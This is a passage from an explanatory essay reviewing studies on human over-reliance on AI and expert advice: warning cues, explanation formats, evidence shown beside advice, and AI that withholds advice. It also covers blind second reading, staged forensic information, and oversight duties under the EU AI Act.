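Qazi and colleagues found that physicians given the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, participants who received flawed recommendations in half of the cases scored 14 points lower. If flawed recommendations lowered scores by about as much in this trial, the cues recovered roughly half of the loss.

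The 7.6 points are an average over sound and flawed recommendations. If the cues made no difference to the sound ones, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points. A gain of 20 points on the flawed ones and a loss of 5 on the sound ones would give almost the same average, but the cues would then do more harm than good if the program was right more than 80% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the cues led doctors to examine the evidence. A doctor who saw a red light might reread the patient's history, or might trust the light instead of ChatGPT. Either response would raise the score, but in the second case the doctor would still be accepting a machine's output uncritically.

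The light is probably better at catching planted errors than natural ones. The researchers wrote these errors into ChatGPT's text, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make them too. When a model makes its own mistake, perhaps because the case resembles a more common disease, other models may well make the same one, and the light would then be green. A trial with unaltered recommendations would be a harder test.

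### Explanations and evidence

In many experiments, explanations have not helped people spot an AI's errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this is because checking an explanation often takes as much effort as doing the task. If an AI justifies its calorie estimate for a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, a person can check the estimate only by working out the calories in each ingredient themselves.

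They tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance when the mazes were easy, but reduced it when the mazes were hard and took much more effort to solve alone. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when participants earned more money for a right answer. In the checking model, a good explanation lowers c by making the AI's answer easier to check. Image explanations may have done little for the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment because a doctor still has to interpret an X-ray after a program has highlighted part of it.

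The format of the explanation seems to matter among radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from a plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and from a ranked list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points) could have been due to chance.

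Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice only weakly support their view that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with a plain diagnosis. The step-by-step output was also right more often (80% of cases, against 75%), so part of the benefit may have come from better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

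The ranked list looks riskier, since radiologists gave its top diagnosis in 63–80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. Perhaps, instead of encouraging doubt, the list of alternatives gave the impression that the AI had already considered and rejected the other possibilities. But the formats failed on different cases, and radiologists may get some of those cases wrong anyway.

A more direct approach is to put the evidence next to the advice. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and they decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Unlike most researchers in this field, the team recorded whether people opened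 the evidence.

About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that supplied links to outside sources, only 10–28% of people clicked on them. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that people check much more when they can do so with one click and without leaving the page.

Participants still used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73.4% of the right ones. So opening the evidence did not guarantee that they understood it or gave it enough weight. Because every participant had access to the documents, the study can't show how much worse people would have done without them.

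Adding an explanation did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts, but they looked at less of the evidence. The share who opened every document was 83% without an explanation and 55–57% with one. This fits the maze studies. When the evidence is already a click away, an explanation can't make checking much easier, and some people treat it as a substitute for checking.

In their pilot interviews, Warren and colleagues at first set no time limit and asked people to judge whether each claim was true. People often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit and changed the question to get them to consider the AI's verdict. Over-reliance may sometimes result less from trust in a machine than from a task that leaves no time to read the evidence.

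### Programs that sometimes decline to advise

A program could also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases, and it withholds advice in 20 cases that include seven of its ten errors. It is then right in 77 of the remaining 80, or about 96%. In the checking model, the specialist should check the original program's advice but can reasonably accept advice from the more selective one.

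This assumes that people don't change how they treat the advice they still receive. Wolczynski and colleagues tested that assumption with 455 people who made eight financial decisions. The AI advised some participants on every decision. For others, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the decisions, after an introduction explaining that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. They then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

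| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| rated their own financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Confident participants stayed receptive when the AI sometimes declined to advise, whereas their acceptance fell over the experiment when it always advised. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this difference to confident people finding it tiring to keep comparing the AI's view with their own. These participants did report less effort when the AI sometimes declined, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance.

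All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the result concerns under-reliance. Confident users who become more open to good advice might become just as open to bad advice. The researchers also chose at random when the AI would decline to answer, whereas a real system would be designed to withhold its worst answers. Such a system's effect on over-reliance would depend on how well it can identify those answers, which this experiment could not measure.

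### Second readers and staged information

All of these trials used AI advice. Medicine and forensic science have older procedures that protect people from the influence of a human colleague. These procedures resemble the remedy of having people make their own decision before they see the advice.

In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. In a blind second reading, the second radiologist doesn't see the first's verdict. Klompenhouwer and colleagues compared blind and non-blind second readings in a Dutch programme and reported in 2015 that the blind ones detected a larger share of cancers but also led to more recalls of healthy women. The same trade-off between g and h therefore appears when the adviser is a person.

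Forensic laboratories face a similar problem when an examiner comparing fingerprints already knows that the suspect has confessed. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five experienced examiners pairs of prints that each had matched years earlier, but told them the prints came from a notorious FBI misidentification. Four of the five no longer called them a match. Some laboratories now release information in stages. The examiner first analyses the crime-scene print and records the result, then sees the suspect's print, and learns other facts about the case only if they are needed. The 2006 experiment is evidence of the problem but did not test staged release, and direct trials of this remedy are scarce.

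A court could also present a competence report in stages. The judge would read the interview notes and test scores and write down a provisional view before reading the psychologist's conclusion. This would at least ensure that the judge looked at the evidence. It might not improve the rulings, because a judge with no training in psychology may form a poor first view and then stick to it even when the psychologist is right.

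A second examiner is probably more useful to such a judge. Hawaii's three independent examiners already provide something close to blind second reading. A court could use disagreement between examiners much as Qazi's doctors could use a red light, and hold a full hearing when they disagree. This would require a second evaluation for every defendant, including the large majority whose examiners would agree.

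Warnings are harder to transfer from AI systems to human experts. A hospital that has tested a program can show the program's error rate on the screen, but nobody knows how often examiners' opinions about competence are wrong. The nearest substitute is the rate at which examiners disagree.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include programs that help judges research and interpret facts and law, as well as many medical devices. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically, which the article calls automation bias.

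Vicente and Matute tried to create awareness with warnings, but the results were inconsistent. They also note that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills supervisors need. A hospital could display a warning that nobody acts on and argue that it had complied.

Article 14 is more concrete about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, because it prescribes a procedure rather than a state of mind. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This is similar to a second reading, though some police and border work is exempt.

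The duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not apply when the adviser is a person, so a judge in the EU may soon have a legal safeguard against deferring too readily to a program but not to a psychologist, whose opinion settles far more cases. The rules on human experts work differently. In US federal courts, for example, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows expert testimony only if it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but it does not require anyone to guard against over-relying on the expert once the testimony is admitted.

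### Design choices by strength of evidence

| Design choice | Evidence that it reduces errors from bad advice | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| a second reader who doesn't see the first verdict | fairly good for mammograms | more false alarms, and little evidence from courts |
| a decision, with a reason, before the advice appears | moderate | no clear gain in the simulated criminal cases |
| a mark on the particular cases that look doubtful | moderate, from one trial with doctors | planted errors, and an unknown cost when the advice is sound |
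| explanations that are quicker to check than the task | moderate, mostly from mazes | mixed results in medicine |
| evidence on the same screen as the advice | limited | people opened it, but no group went without it |
| a general warning about errors | weak | worked in one experiment and hardly at all in the next |
| a program that sometimes declines to advise | none so far | tested only with sound advice |
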